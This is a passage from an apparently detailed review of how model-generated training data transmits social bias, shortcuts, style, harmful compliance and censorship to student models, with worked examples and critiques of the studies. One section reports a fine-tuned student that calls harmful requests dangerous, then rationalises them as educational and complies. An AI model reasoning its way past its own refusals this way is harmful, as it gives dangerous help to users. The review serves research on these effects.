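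### Six types of prompt and a neutral one

Li and colleagues had Llama write short biographies and answer survey questions. They varied three features of the prompts:

- A *contextual* prompt describes one person. A *contrastive* prompt describes two and makes Llama choose between them. For example, a man and a woman are software engineers at the same company, and Llama writes a biography of the outstanding one.
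- A *single* prompt gives one trait, such as gender. An *intersectional* prompt gives several, such as age, gender and culture.
- An *explicit* prompt states the traits. An *implicit* prompt only gives a name that suggests them, such as João.

A name suggests gender and culture together, so implicit prompts are always intersectional, which leaves six types of prompt. The gender experiments also used a neutral prompt that mentions only a profession. Llama is never prompted to stereotype, so any stereotype in the answers comes from the model itself.

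They combined Llama's texts with human data. For gender, they used 3,600 real biographies from Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies labelled by gender and profession. There were 600 for each of six professions, half of them about women. For culture, they used 2,833 examples from a set of international survey questions, treating people's average answers as correct. The cultures were Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish.

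In this study, the biased share γ (0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%) is the share of the training set that Llama wrote, whether or not a given text is biased. A change at a higher γ can therefore come from bias or from any other difference between Llama's writing and people's.

### Results by task

The table shows what happened to Llama when its own texts replaced or joined human ones in the training data.

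| Task | Measure | Effect of Llama's data |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the profession in a biography | Accuracy | Higher for men, lower for women |
| Salary advice | Average salary | Higher for both, but more so for men |
| Hiring advice | Share of candidates chosen | More Spanish candidates, fewer Arabic ones |
| Detecting bias; detecting abuse | Macro-F1 | Worse, even with small shares |
| Detecting offensive language, hate speech, spam and vulgarity | Macro-F1 | Usually better with shares of 10% to 20% |
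| Writing stories | Share of negative adjectives | Higher for Arabic characters, lower for some others |

The split between men and women in the first row appeared with every type of prompt and every share of generated data. Contrastive prompts lowered accuracy on women's biographies the most. Li and colleagues suggest that a model learns group differences more strongly from a direct comparison than from a description of one person.

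In the salary advice task, the model recommended a yearly salary for each of 60 real biographies per profession, half of them women's. Real biographies of men and women differ in more than gender, so the gap between the salaries recommended for men and women at any one time does not measure discrimination. The change in the gap is more informative because it compares models before and after training. The gap widened with every type of prompt except the contrastive implicit one.

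For hiring advice, the model was told that eight candidates, a man and a woman from each culture, had similar qualifications, and it chose one of them 60 times per profession. The selection rate rose more for Spanish men than for Spanish women, especially when Llama had written 20% or 50% of the training data. Arabic candidates of both sexes were chosen less often in almost every condition. Because the model can pick only one name each time, this decline may be a side effect of the new preference for Spanish candidates instead of a separate bias against Arabic ones.

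The largest hiring disparities came from the neutral prompts, which mention neither gender nor culture. This may be because Llama often gave its unnamed professionals Spanish names, so the student saw those names next to those professions. Counting the names in the generated biographies would test this explanation. The explanation would not account for men gaining more than women, though, because most of the neutral biographies were about women.

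### Models that moved the other way

Li and colleagues repeated the salary and hiring tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and got the opposite results. After training, it recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women, and it chose fewer men and more women with every type of prompt. The researchers suggest that alignment training made GPT-4o-mini favour historically disadvantaged groups, and that its own texts then strengthened this tendency.

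That may be right, but alignment training alone can't explain the difference, because the version of Llama in the study had also had it. The two experiments also differed in size. The GPT-4o-mini experiment used 89,600 biographies from seven professions, about 25 times as many as the Llama experiment, and replaced half of them with generated texts.

Four Qwen3 models moved in the same direction as Llama, towards higher salaries for men and fewer female hires. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model moved in the same direction as GPT-4o-mini. So a developer can't predict which group will benefit just from knowing that a model wrote the data. A shift towards women isn't fairer if the model already favours them, because the shift widens the gap.

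### How solid the cultural results are

Li and colleagues divided the language-detection tasks into those directly about bias, such as detecting homophobia or insults, and those less related to it, such as detecting spam. They found that generated data harmed performance in the first group but often helped in the second, and they suggest it helped because a little extra data let the model generalise better. The abstract of the 2026 version mentions only the harm.

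The division between tasks directly related to bias and less related tasks is not consistent across cultures. A Portuguese test set about misogyny counts as directly related, but a Spanish set of tweets collected to identify misogyny counts as less related because its task is called offensive language detection. Another Spanish set in the less related group covers hate speech against immigrants and women. Spanish was also the only culture whose scores on less related tasks improved even when half of the data was generated. Because the group includes these two sets, it is hard to attribute the improvement to the tasks having little to do with bias.

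The Chinese results come from only one test set in each group, and the one in the less related group is about spam. The researchers also trained the Arabic model for five passes over the data and the others for three. This weakens comparisons between Arabic and the other cultures, but doesn't affect comparisons between values of γ within one culture.

### Looking for the cause

Li and colleagues looked for causes in the generated data and found three differences from the human data.

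When Llama answered survey questions about values as a member of a given culture, its answers differed from those of real people, more so for Arabic and Chinese respondents than for Portuguese and Spanish ones. These labels are wrong in a predictable direction, so a student model trained on them learns a distorted picture of what people in those cultures think. The mismatch is consistent with the worse results on tasks about bias, although those results worsened for all four cultures.

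With neutral prompts, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for every profession except architect, including professors and software engineers as well as nurses and painters. The student's accuracy on women's biographies still fell, although this surplus should have raised it if the student had simply copied how often each gender appears with each profession.

The surplus could still have done harm by diluting the real examples. Suppose Llama writes half of a training set of 3,600 biographies, and 70% of its biographies are about women. The set then has 900 real and 1,260 generated biographies of women, and 900 real and 540 generated biographies of men. Real texts make up 42% of the women's biographies and 63% of the men's, so the student learns about women mainly from generated texts and about men mainly from real ones. But dilution could explain only the results for neutral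 prompts. When the prompts stated the gender, Llama did not determine how many biographies were about women, yet accuracy on women's biographies still fell.

The researchers found that the model's internal representations of generated and real texts differed clearly in most cases. They were most alike for contextual questions about culture, where Llama and people answered the same questions, so only the answers could differ. The differences were much larger for contrastive questions, partly because the questions themselves were new, such as which of two people would agree more with a statement.

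These differences are plausible causes, but the analysis doesn't establish how much each one matters. For example, Li and colleagues didn't balance the numbers of men and women in the neutral data and retrain to see whether the effect disappeared. They explain the gender results by arguing that men dominate the pretraining data and that fine-tuning on generated texts makes the model rely more on what it learned from that data. This fits the fall in accuracy for women better than frequency copying does, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini moved the other way on salaries and hiring.

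### What deliberately prompted bias can show

When researchers prompt for particular identities, they can change the type of prompt or the share of generated text, keep the rest of the set-up the same, and see how the student model's answers change. This let Li and colleagues show that adding Llama's texts changed the student's salary advice, and that some types of prompt had larger effects than others.

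This method can't show how much bias an ordinary generated dataset contains, because few developers fill half of a training set with biographies of people whose age, gender and culture they have specified. It also can't separate the effect of stereotypes from the effect of generated text in general, which would take a second set of generated biographies with the same style and length but without differences between men and women. The neutral prompts come closest to ordinary use, and their large effect on hiring suggests that much of the change doesn't depend on naming an identity in the prompt.

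Better evidence on ordinary data comes from the control runs in Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, a study of deliberate attacks. In these runs, an unmodified generator wrote creative texts or code, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them. They then tested it on questions from the BBQ bias test that don't contain enough information to answer. One such question asks which of two people committed a crime, and the correct answer is "unknown". If *s* wrong answers match a stereotype and *a* wrong answers contradict it, the bias score is

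$$100\times\frac{s-a}{s+a}\times(1-\text{accuracy})$$

Suppose a model gets 20% of these questions wrong, and 70% of its wrong answers match the stereotype. Its score is 100 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 8. If it learns to answer "unknown" more often and gets only 10% wrong, the score falls to 4, even though 70% of its wrong answers still match the stereotype. The table shows the average change in the score for stereotypes about Muslims, Black people, poor people and men.

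| Data from an unmodified generator | After 3 passes | After 6 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | −3.44 | −6.40 |
| Code | −7.87 | −6.89 |

Cho and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that fine-tuning on ordinary generated data tends to reduce bias. Llama's average score before training was about −0.6, already close to zero. A fall of 3 to 8 points means that its wrong answers leaned further against the stereotypes, which is a bias in the other direction. In the cleanest control, where the generator also received no prompt about bias, creative writing changed the average score by only +0.89.

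Ordinary generated data therefore need not make a model more stereotyped, but this doesn't contradict the results on salaries and hiring. BBQ lets a model decline to judge, whereas the hiring prompt forces it to pick someone. Fiction and code also have much less to do with gender at work than biographies of professionals do. Weak training in the controls is unlikely to explain the difference, since Cho and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times as high as Li and colleagues used for gender.

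### Repeated rounds

A student model can generate training data for the next model, as when Beam's developers trained on examples from an earlier version of their model. Li and colleagues simulated this over several rounds. In each round, they combined a new sample of 3,600 real biographies with enough neutral biographies generated by the model to make up half of the data.

The biases grew over repeated rounds. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, whereas a single round had raised both. The share of Arabic candidates kept falling and the share of Spanish candidates kept rising, though the rise just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.051). Accuracy at naming professions now fell for men as well as women, so the early advantage for men did not last.

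Simple copying can't produce this growth. Let *g*ₜ be the gap between men and women after round *t*, and suppose that the human data has no gap. A student that reproduces its training data then has a gap of

$$g_{t+1}=\gamma\,g_t$$

With γ = 0.5, a gap of 8 points shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1, because the new human data dilutes it each time. If each student amplifies the generator's gap by a factor *k*, the gap becomes γ*kg*ₜ, which grows only if γ*k* is greater than 1. For the gap to grow when half the data is human, each student would have to more than double the gap it learns from. Small shifts could also add up in the weights if each round continues training the previous student instead of starting afresh.

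By the same reasoning, a steady supply of balanced human data should limit a bias unless student models amplify it strongly.

### Model collapse

Repeated training on generated data can also damage a model more generally. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that indiscriminate use of such data causes irreversible defects, in which the tails of the original distribution (its rare content) disappear. They called this effect *model collapse*.

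Sampling alone can cause collapse. Suppose one biography in a thousand is about a male dietitian, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand biographies. The chance that none of them is about a male dietitian is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model trained only on those biographies would then have no examples to learn from, and neither would its successors. After five rounds, the chance that male dietitians have disappeared is about 73%. A type of person who appears in one in ten biographies has almost no chance of disappearing. Collapse therefore affects minorities first, even if the generator is not biased against them.

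How serious this is depends on whether the human data is kept or replaced. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when each model trains only on generated data, but adding real data in each generation, instead of replacing it, can reduce the problem. One round is also much less dangerous than many. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* reports that a single round of large-scale pretraining on generated data did not necessarily make models worse at predicting text. Results depended on the kind of data, and generated textbooks showed some of the patterns of collapse.

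### Does fairness fail first?

Overall quality can hold up for a while as rare content disappears, so social bias might increase before anyone notices a problem. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin report this effect and call it *fairness collapse*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 real biographies split equally among 28 professions, then trained it for five more rounds on biographies it had generated.

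The model generated these biographies in two ways. In *seeded* generation, it continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so on average about half of each text was human-written. In *few-shot* generation, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real ones. In the *recursive* runs, each round continued from the previous round's model and discarded the older generated data.

To measure bias, the researchers had the model read real biographies and choose between the correct profession and one fixed alternative, such as nurse or physician. For each profession *c*, they took the share of men's biographies that the model got right and subtracted the share for women:

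$$EO_c = \mathrm{TPR}_{c,\text{men}}-\mathrm{TPR}_{c,\text{women}}$$

TPR stands for true positive rate. The *equal-opportunity gap* combines the 28 differences into one number:

$$\text{Gap}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c} EO_c^2}$$

Suppose there were only two professions. The model recognises 90% of male surgeons and 80% of female ones, a difference of 10 points. It recognises 70% of male nurses and 90% of female ones, a difference of −20 points. A plain average would be −5 because the two differences partly cancel out. Squaring the differences, averaging the squares and taking the square root prevents this and gives a gap of 15.8 points. It also gives large differences more weight.

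The table shows this gap, followed by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The human-text column reports a control in which the model kept training on the same real biographies.

| Extra rounds | Human text | Seeded, recursive | Few-shot, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 / 42.1% | 13.18 / 42.1% | 13.18 / 42.1% |
| 1 | 12.57 / 40.3% | 15.84 / 42.0% | 16.36 / 40.6% |
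| 2 | 11.31 / 38.2% | 15.37 / 39.5% | 18.82 / 38.8% |
| 3 | 12.44 / 36.3% | 15.90 / 35.5% | 15.64 / 29.2% |
| 4 | 12.57 / 34.6% | 20.37 / 33.8% | 13.93 / 26.9% |
| 5 | – | 19.38 / 32.1% | 13.45 / 24.6% |

The study's best evidence comes from its control, which used human text. After four extra rounds, MMLU scores had fallen almost as far with human text as with seeded text, so most of that decline came from training a small model only on biographies, whoever wrote them. The equal-opportunity gap, however, stayed below its starting value with human text and rose by 7 points with seeded text.

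The researchers also ran a version in which each round restarted from the same model, so damage from continued training could not build up. The gap still rose, to as much as 18.34 with seeded text and 19.66 with few-shot text, while the MMLU score never fell below 37%. Across all four set-ups, the gap was above 13.18 after each of the 20 rounds of generated text. Training on its own biographies therefore probably made this model treat men and women less equally.

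The professions with the largest changes mostly moved towards the stereotype. By the fifth seeded recursive round, the model, choosing between "attorney" and "paralegal", recognised male attorneys 49 points more often than female ones, up from 21. It recognised male nurses 43 points less often than female ones, up from 9.

The claim that fairness fails first is weaker. Fairness did fail before accuracy at naming professions, which was slightly higher after four seeded recursive rounds (81.9%) than at the start (80.1%), even though the gap had widened by half. Whether fairness failed before MMLU performance depends on how large a change counts as failure. In the first seeded round, the gap rose by 2.7 points while the MMLU score hardly changed. But the gap rose most sharply in the fourth round, when the MMLU score had already fallen by nearly 7 points.

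Early rises of that size are also hard to tell from noise. In the restarted seeded runs, the gap fell by 3.3 points in one round and rose by 4.2 in the next. Individual professions varied much more. The difference for physicians was 5 points in the third seeded recursive round, 44 in the fourth and 12 in the fifth. Part of the peak at 20.37 may therefore be due to chance, and repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much of it is.

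Proskurina and colleagues also point out that perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict, improved as bias rose. In the seeded recursive runs, it fell from 16.07 to 10.55. A value of 16 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. However, the researchers measured perplexity on each round's own training data, and a model's own writing is usually easier for it to predict than human writing. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model got better at predicting human text. Its biographies had visible faults from the start, including one from the first round that ends with a copyright notice from a music website.

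A falling gap can mean that a model is getting worse for both men and women rather than recovering, so the gap is only informative alongside accuracy. In the few-shot results, the gap peaked in the second round and then fell almost back to its starting value. By then, the MMLU score was at the level of guessing, and accuracy at naming professions had dropped to 71.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that guesses on every biography gets men's and women's professions right equally often, so its gap is zero.

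Other measures of bias gave mixed results. On SoFA, a benchmark of gender stereotypes, the bias score doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 over the five seeded recursive rounds. On another, CrowS-Pairs, the model preferred the stereotyped sentence of a pair 57.8% of the time at the start and 55.6% at the end, with no steady trend in between.

These results all come from *continued pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict every token of raw text instead of only the answers to prompts. Instruction data usually covers a wider range of subjects, and a model with half a billion parameters writes much worse biographies than the models developers use as generators. Li and colleagues used fine-tuning and a model 16 times as large, and the gaps still widened over repeated rounds. But accuracy fell for both men and women in those runs, so they don't clearly support the idea that fairness fails before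 general performance does.

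## Performance outside the domain of the training data

A pattern that a student learns from generated data can raise its accuracy on similar text and lower it elsewhere. This happens when the student learns a *shortcut*, a rule for picking the answer from an artefact instead of doing the task. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes the typical result as good scores on tests that resemble the training data and failures when the data changes.

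### How a shortcut fails

Suppose a student learns to tell positive reviews from negative ones using film reviews that a model wrote. The generator mostly put exclamation marks in positive reviews, so the student calls any review with an exclamation mark positive. Such reviews make up 40% of the total, and the shortcut is right for 90% of them. On the other 60%, the student reads the text and is right 85% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

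$$0.4\times 0.90+0.6\times 0.85=0.87$$

The developer then uses the student on hotel reviews that people wrote. Angry guests use exclamation marks as often as happy ones, so the shortcut is right only half the time:

$$0.4\times 0.50+0.6\times 0.85=0.71$$

The student's accuracy is 16 points lower on hotel reviews than on film reviews, although it can classify both equally well from their content. If it had classified every review that way, it would have scored 85% in both domains. The shortcut therefore raises accuracy by 2 points on film reviews and lowers it by 14 on hotel reviews. A test on more generated film reviews would show only the gain.

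The student's accuracy falls by the share of cases in which it uses the shortcut, multiplied by the drop in the shortcut's reliability. If reliability drops by 40 points, a student that uses the shortcut in 10% of cases loses 4 points. A shortcut can also stay reliable in some new tasks but not in others. This might partly explain why Llama's texts hurt abuse detection but often helped spam detection in the experiments of Li and colleagues, though they did not test this explanation.

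### Artefacts in model-written inference data

The clearest evidence of how strong these cues can get comes from natural language inference, where researchers can compare model-written data directly with a human original. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had GPT-4, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B rewrite part of SNLI, the dataset in which crowdworkers' use of words such as "nobody" signaled contradictions. The models received almost the same instructions as the crowdworkers, along with about a third of the photo captions. For each caption, each model wrote one sentence that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false, which produced 133,629 training pairs per model. The researchers discarded a fourth dataset, from Google's PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of the labels they checked.

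They then trained BERT, a small text classifier, on the hypotheses alone. It scored 72% on the human data, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's. Guessing would score about 33%.

GPT-4's data had both the strongest artefacts and the most accurate labels. In samples of 300 pairs, the researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the crowdworkers' labels in SNLI. A developer who checked only label accuracy would have preferred GPT-4's data.

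The models used the same kinds of shortcut as people but repeated them far more often. For a caption about two women hiking in the wilderness, a crowdworker wrote a contradiction that put the women in a living room, while GPT-4 wrote one that had them swimming in a pool. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, the earlier version of the study, reports that the phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. GPT-4 received one caption at a time, with no record of how often it had already used the idea, whereas SNLI's workers were advised not to reuse sentences.

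Some cues came from the prompt. Llama used "Someone" in about 4,000 hypotheses, practically all neutral, and the word appears in the prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis. An even simpler classifier, given only the ten most informative words, scored above 60% on each of the generated datasets, but on SNLI it barely beat always choosing the most common label.

Proebsting and Poliak tested each caption-blind classifier on all four datasets to find out whether the cues are specific to one generator. The table gives BERT's accuracy.

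| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (people) | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Three classifiers, each trained on one model's text, scored between 68% and 81% when tested on another model's text, with an average of 73.5%. They averaged 58% on human text. The models' text therefore shares many cues, even though the models come from different companies, and these cues are less useful for classifying human text.

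Part of that difference arises because human text has weaker cues to exploit. Even the classifier trained on SNLI scored only 72% on human text, so GPT-4's classifier, at 65%, had learned most of the available cues, while Mistral's, at 51%, had not. The top row also complicates the idea that models have their own separate set of artefacts. Cues learned from human text worked better on GPT-4's text than on human text, presumably because GPT-4's text contains many of the same cues more consistently.

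Proebsting and Poliak also looked for social bias and found gender stereotypes much like those in SNLI. GPT-4's hypotheses linked "woman" with "oven", "baking" and "bikini", and "man" with "mowing" and "suit". The associations with race and age were unclear, and the models mentioned race much less often than the crowdworkers did. When a caption mentioned women, words that stood out in GPT-4's contradictions included "suits", "meeting" and "business". A student that reads both sentences could learn to use the stereotype that women don't attend business meetings as a shortcut to predict contradiction, but Proebsting and Poliak did not test this.

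These results measure how much a student *could* gain from the artefacts. The classifiers are small models that had no access to the premise, not instruction-tuned models solving the whole task. Proebsting and Poliak cite evidence that models which see both sentences do use the premise, and they say it is unclear how much the artefacts would harm such a model. They also used only one prompt, and a different one might have produced different artefacts.

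### Whether a full student uses the shortcut

In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested a student that was given both sentences. They used HANS, which tests whether inference models rely on word overlap. For example, "The dog chased the cat" doesn't entail "The cat chased the dog", although both use the same words. A student that predicts entailment from word overlap gets such pairs wrong.

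The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B to write examples in the style of MultiNLI, the human-written successor to SNLI, and another copy to classify them. They then trained the classifier further on up to 73,080 generated examples. They expected its MultiNLI score to rise and its HANS score to fall.

Only one of the six starting versions of the classifier, which differed in how much human data they had already been trained on, clearly showed this pattern. Training on more human data usually gave somewhat better results on HANS than training on generated data, but the gap was smaller than the researchers had expected. When they selected generated examples so that every entailed pair had full word overlap and no other pair did, accuracy on the misleading HANS pairs fell towards zero. So the student could learn the shortcut, but did not learn it strongly from the ordinary generated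 data.

This is because overlap predicted entailment about as strongly in the generated data as in MultiNLI. Among examples with full overlap, 92% were entailments in the generated data and 90% in MultiNLI. Zhang and Pavlick had fine-tuned their generator on MultiNLI, so it probably reproduced the word patterns of the human data closely. GPT-4, given only instructions, produced much stronger cues than people did, so the reassuring result may not extend to data like GPT-4's.

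Instruction-tuned models can also rely on such shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that they associate certain sentence structures with certain subjects, which lowers their performance when a familiar structure appears in an unfamiliar domain. The link to training data is uncertain for GPT-4o and Llama-4, because the researchers could not confirm that those models had trained on the instruction set in question.

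### Style without ability

A student model can adopt its generator's style in every domain but gain ability only in the domains that the data covers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed this at a time when many developers believed that fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers could produce an open model nearly as good as ChatGPT. The researchers trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's responses in conversations that users had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

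Results differed on tests of knowledge. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17% | 20% |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 ChatGPT examples in the style of the test | 22% | 27% |

The broad data was more than ten times larger than the targeted data, but it lowered the score. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between conversational training data and the test. The scoring may also have contributed, since the test requires an exact match and a conversational response can fail even when it contains the correct answer.

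The students' style became very similar to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, the student with the most training data 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself, when given the same prompt again, 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of the original model's answers and 98% of that student's. In one example, the student explains a machine-learning method in the same confident, well-organised format as ChatGPT, but the explanation is completely wrong.

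The student models also learned ChatGPT's tendency to decline, which made them less toxic on prompts designed to provoke toxicity. The limits on ability were observed when base models were weak and answers were short. Stronger student models trained on long reasoning have since done much better outside the training domain.

### Training on generated reasoning

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models on mathematics and tested them on code, science, instruction following and safety. Their main dataset has 20,480 problems with answers from Qwen3-32B, including the long "thinking" text that precedes each final solution. They kept only answers that reached the correct result. They trained on the whole set eight times, for 640 steps.

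The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over three runs. Step 80 is the end of the first pass through the data.

| Step | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| 20 | 68.2% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% |
| 80 | 90.6% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% |
| 640 | 95.3% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% |

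Every score fell at first, then rose above its starting value. After eight passes through the mathematics data, the model was slightly better at following instructions than before training. A developer who stopped after one pass would conclude that training on mathematics makes a model worse at following instructions.

On the science questions, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to 23,300 by step 20, then shrank to 9,000 by the end of training. These lengths suggest that the student copied the generator's long-windedness before it learned to reason productively. Some of the early fall in performance probably comes from answers that were cut off at the researchers' limit of 32,768 tokens. In one case, a student at step 40 reached an unsolvable equation and used all its tokens without giving an answer.

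Repeating a smaller set of examples also improved science results, from 46.8% with one pass over 20,000 examples to 59.9% with eight passes over 2,500, using the same number and size of training steps. In a repeat of the main experiment with answers from another generator, DeepSeek-R1, the scores dipped and recovered in the same way.

The benefit outside mathematics does not seem to depend on mathematical content. Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B on Qwen3-32B's attempts at Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 77.8% to 91.5% in mathematics and from 37.5% to 43.8% in code, but fell from 64.2% to 61.3% in instruction following. The attempts contain hardly any facts, but they show a model trying an approach, checking it and going back.

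A weak student, Qwen3-1.7B, gained less from the same mathematics data. It finished slightly below its starting scores in both mathematics and code, and it was still writing about 28,000 tokens per science question. Ren and colleagues describe its gains as marginal or negative on all benchmarks, but in their full results its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 22.0% to 33.7%.

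These results all concern generated answers, but the study's finding about poor data concerns human-written ones. The solutions in NuminaMath, the low-quality dataset, are often short or missing steps. The table compares these human-written solutions with Qwen3-32B's final solutions to the same questions, after the researchers removed the thinking text.

| Training data for Qwen3-14B | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following |
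|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Generated solutions, no thinking text | 82.4% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 52.8% |

The human-written data therefore harmed performance outside its domain the most. The two sets of solutions differ in author, length and completeness as well as correctness, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. It also does not show how wrong or biased generated answers would affect performance, because the researchers had filtered out generated answers with wrong results.

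### The effect on safety

Training on the mathematics data also made the students less safe. Ren and colleagues gave them 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. Qwen3-14B fully complied with 20.0% of the requests before training and 53.7% afterwards. When the researchers trained it on the same questions and solutions without the thinking text, it fully complied with 23.3%, so almost all of the increase depended on the thinking text.

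The researchers suggest that long reasoning teaches a student to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including refusals. After training, the student often wrote that a request was dangerous, then wrote that its purpose was educational, and complied. Fixed rules detected this self-justification in 6.3% of answers before training, 31.0% after training without the thinking text and 67.3% after training with it. These figures probably exaggerate the change, because the rules require more than two telltale phrases in an answer's thinking text, and longer texts are more likely to contain them.

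This may not be bias inheritance in the strict sense, because the experiment doesn't establish that Qwen3-32B rationalizes giving harmful answers in the same way. The student may have developed the habit by applying a useful method where it does harm. Either way, a developer who checked the mathematics data would find nothing harmful in it.

### Censorship in a finance student

A student can also learn a skill from a generator without acquiring one of the generator's other traits. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla reported such a case for their company, CTGT, in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (July 2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that often refuses or softens answers on politically sensitive subjects, and tested whether the student had become more censored.

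Each sensitive question was paired with a similar question about another country as a control. For example, one pair covered the causes of the famine during China's Great Leap Forward and of the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. DeepSeek blamed the first on bad weather and poor management and declined to give a death toll. It blamed the second on Stalin and forced collectivisation, and gave a toll of three to five million. The controls help distinguish censorship from a general avoidance of grim subjects, which would lead a model to avoid both questions.

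Four models from different American companies scored every answer from 0 to 100 for censorship. The table gives the averages for 76 pairs on core political topics. A few pairs had no valid scores for some models.

| Model | Sensitive questions | Controls | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (generator) | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
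| Trained on its own corrected answers | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
| Trained on DeepSeek's answers | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

The student's gap was not significantly different from that of the untrained model. Another 76 pairs covered politically important economic events, such as a freeze on deposits at rural banks in Henan. With both sets combined, DeepSeek's gap was 32.02 points, while the three GPT-OSS models had gaps between 2.58 and 3.94 points. Training did improve the student's financial reasoning, so the result isn't simply a failure to learn from DeepSeek.

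CTGT has a commercial interest in this result. The same article promotes the company's finance models, saying that one costs 62 times less per query than a rival. Customers are more likely to buy models trained with help from Chinese models if they believe these don't inherit the censorship. CTGT did publish its questions, scoring rules, code and models, so others can repeat the test. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the experiment was based on the theory that the student would inherit some censorship through a kind of subliminal learning. That theory was doubtful because the two models come from different companies.

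The more serious limit is what the training data left out. In *Show HN*, a discussion of the test on the forum Hacker News, a reader quotes CTGT as saying that the data contained no China-sensitive content, and asks how anyone could have expected the censorship to transfer. The objection is fair, but it wasn't certain in advance that the censorship wouldn't transfer. Google DeepMind found that Gemini's date confusion survived the removal of all prompts about dates. However, the remaining answers there covered many subjects and the student was a pretrained model with few settled habits, whereas CTGT's data covered one subject and its student already had a way of answering political questions. Further evidence that behaviour can transfer comes from *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, in which Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) artificially steered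 two generators towards unwanted behaviour and found that it reached students through harmless data.

*R1dacted* (2025), an independent study of an earlier DeepSeek model, supports CTGT's result. The study collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censors and gave them to six smaller student models, which DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. The student models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the prompts. The study counted refusals and stock pro-government answers, so it could have missed the subtler softening that CTGT's judges scored.

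The same study also tested training data that did include the sensitive subject. The researchers added R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the result. With 30 such answers, or about 3% of the data, the student censored 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, it censored 82.0%, or 98.5% when all ten were the same refusal sentence. Censorship also spread to sensitive Chinese topics that the added answers didn't cover. On science questions, the student more often answered without reasoning first, as R1 does when it censors. Its scores on three mathematics and science benchmarks hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the censorship.

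## Size, family and number of the generating models

Developers often choose the largest or highest-scoring generator they can afford. Whether that is a good choice depends on what they want from the student. The generator can affect the student's task score, its robustness (how hard it is to get harmful answers from it) and its biases, and a change that improves one can worsen another.

Researchers who compare generators of different sizes mostly measure only the task score. Of the six studies discussed below, one also measures a model's bias toward its own text, and none measures social bias. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and Llama moved in opposite directions on salaries and hiring, but the two models differ in much more than size.

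### Larger generators and task scores

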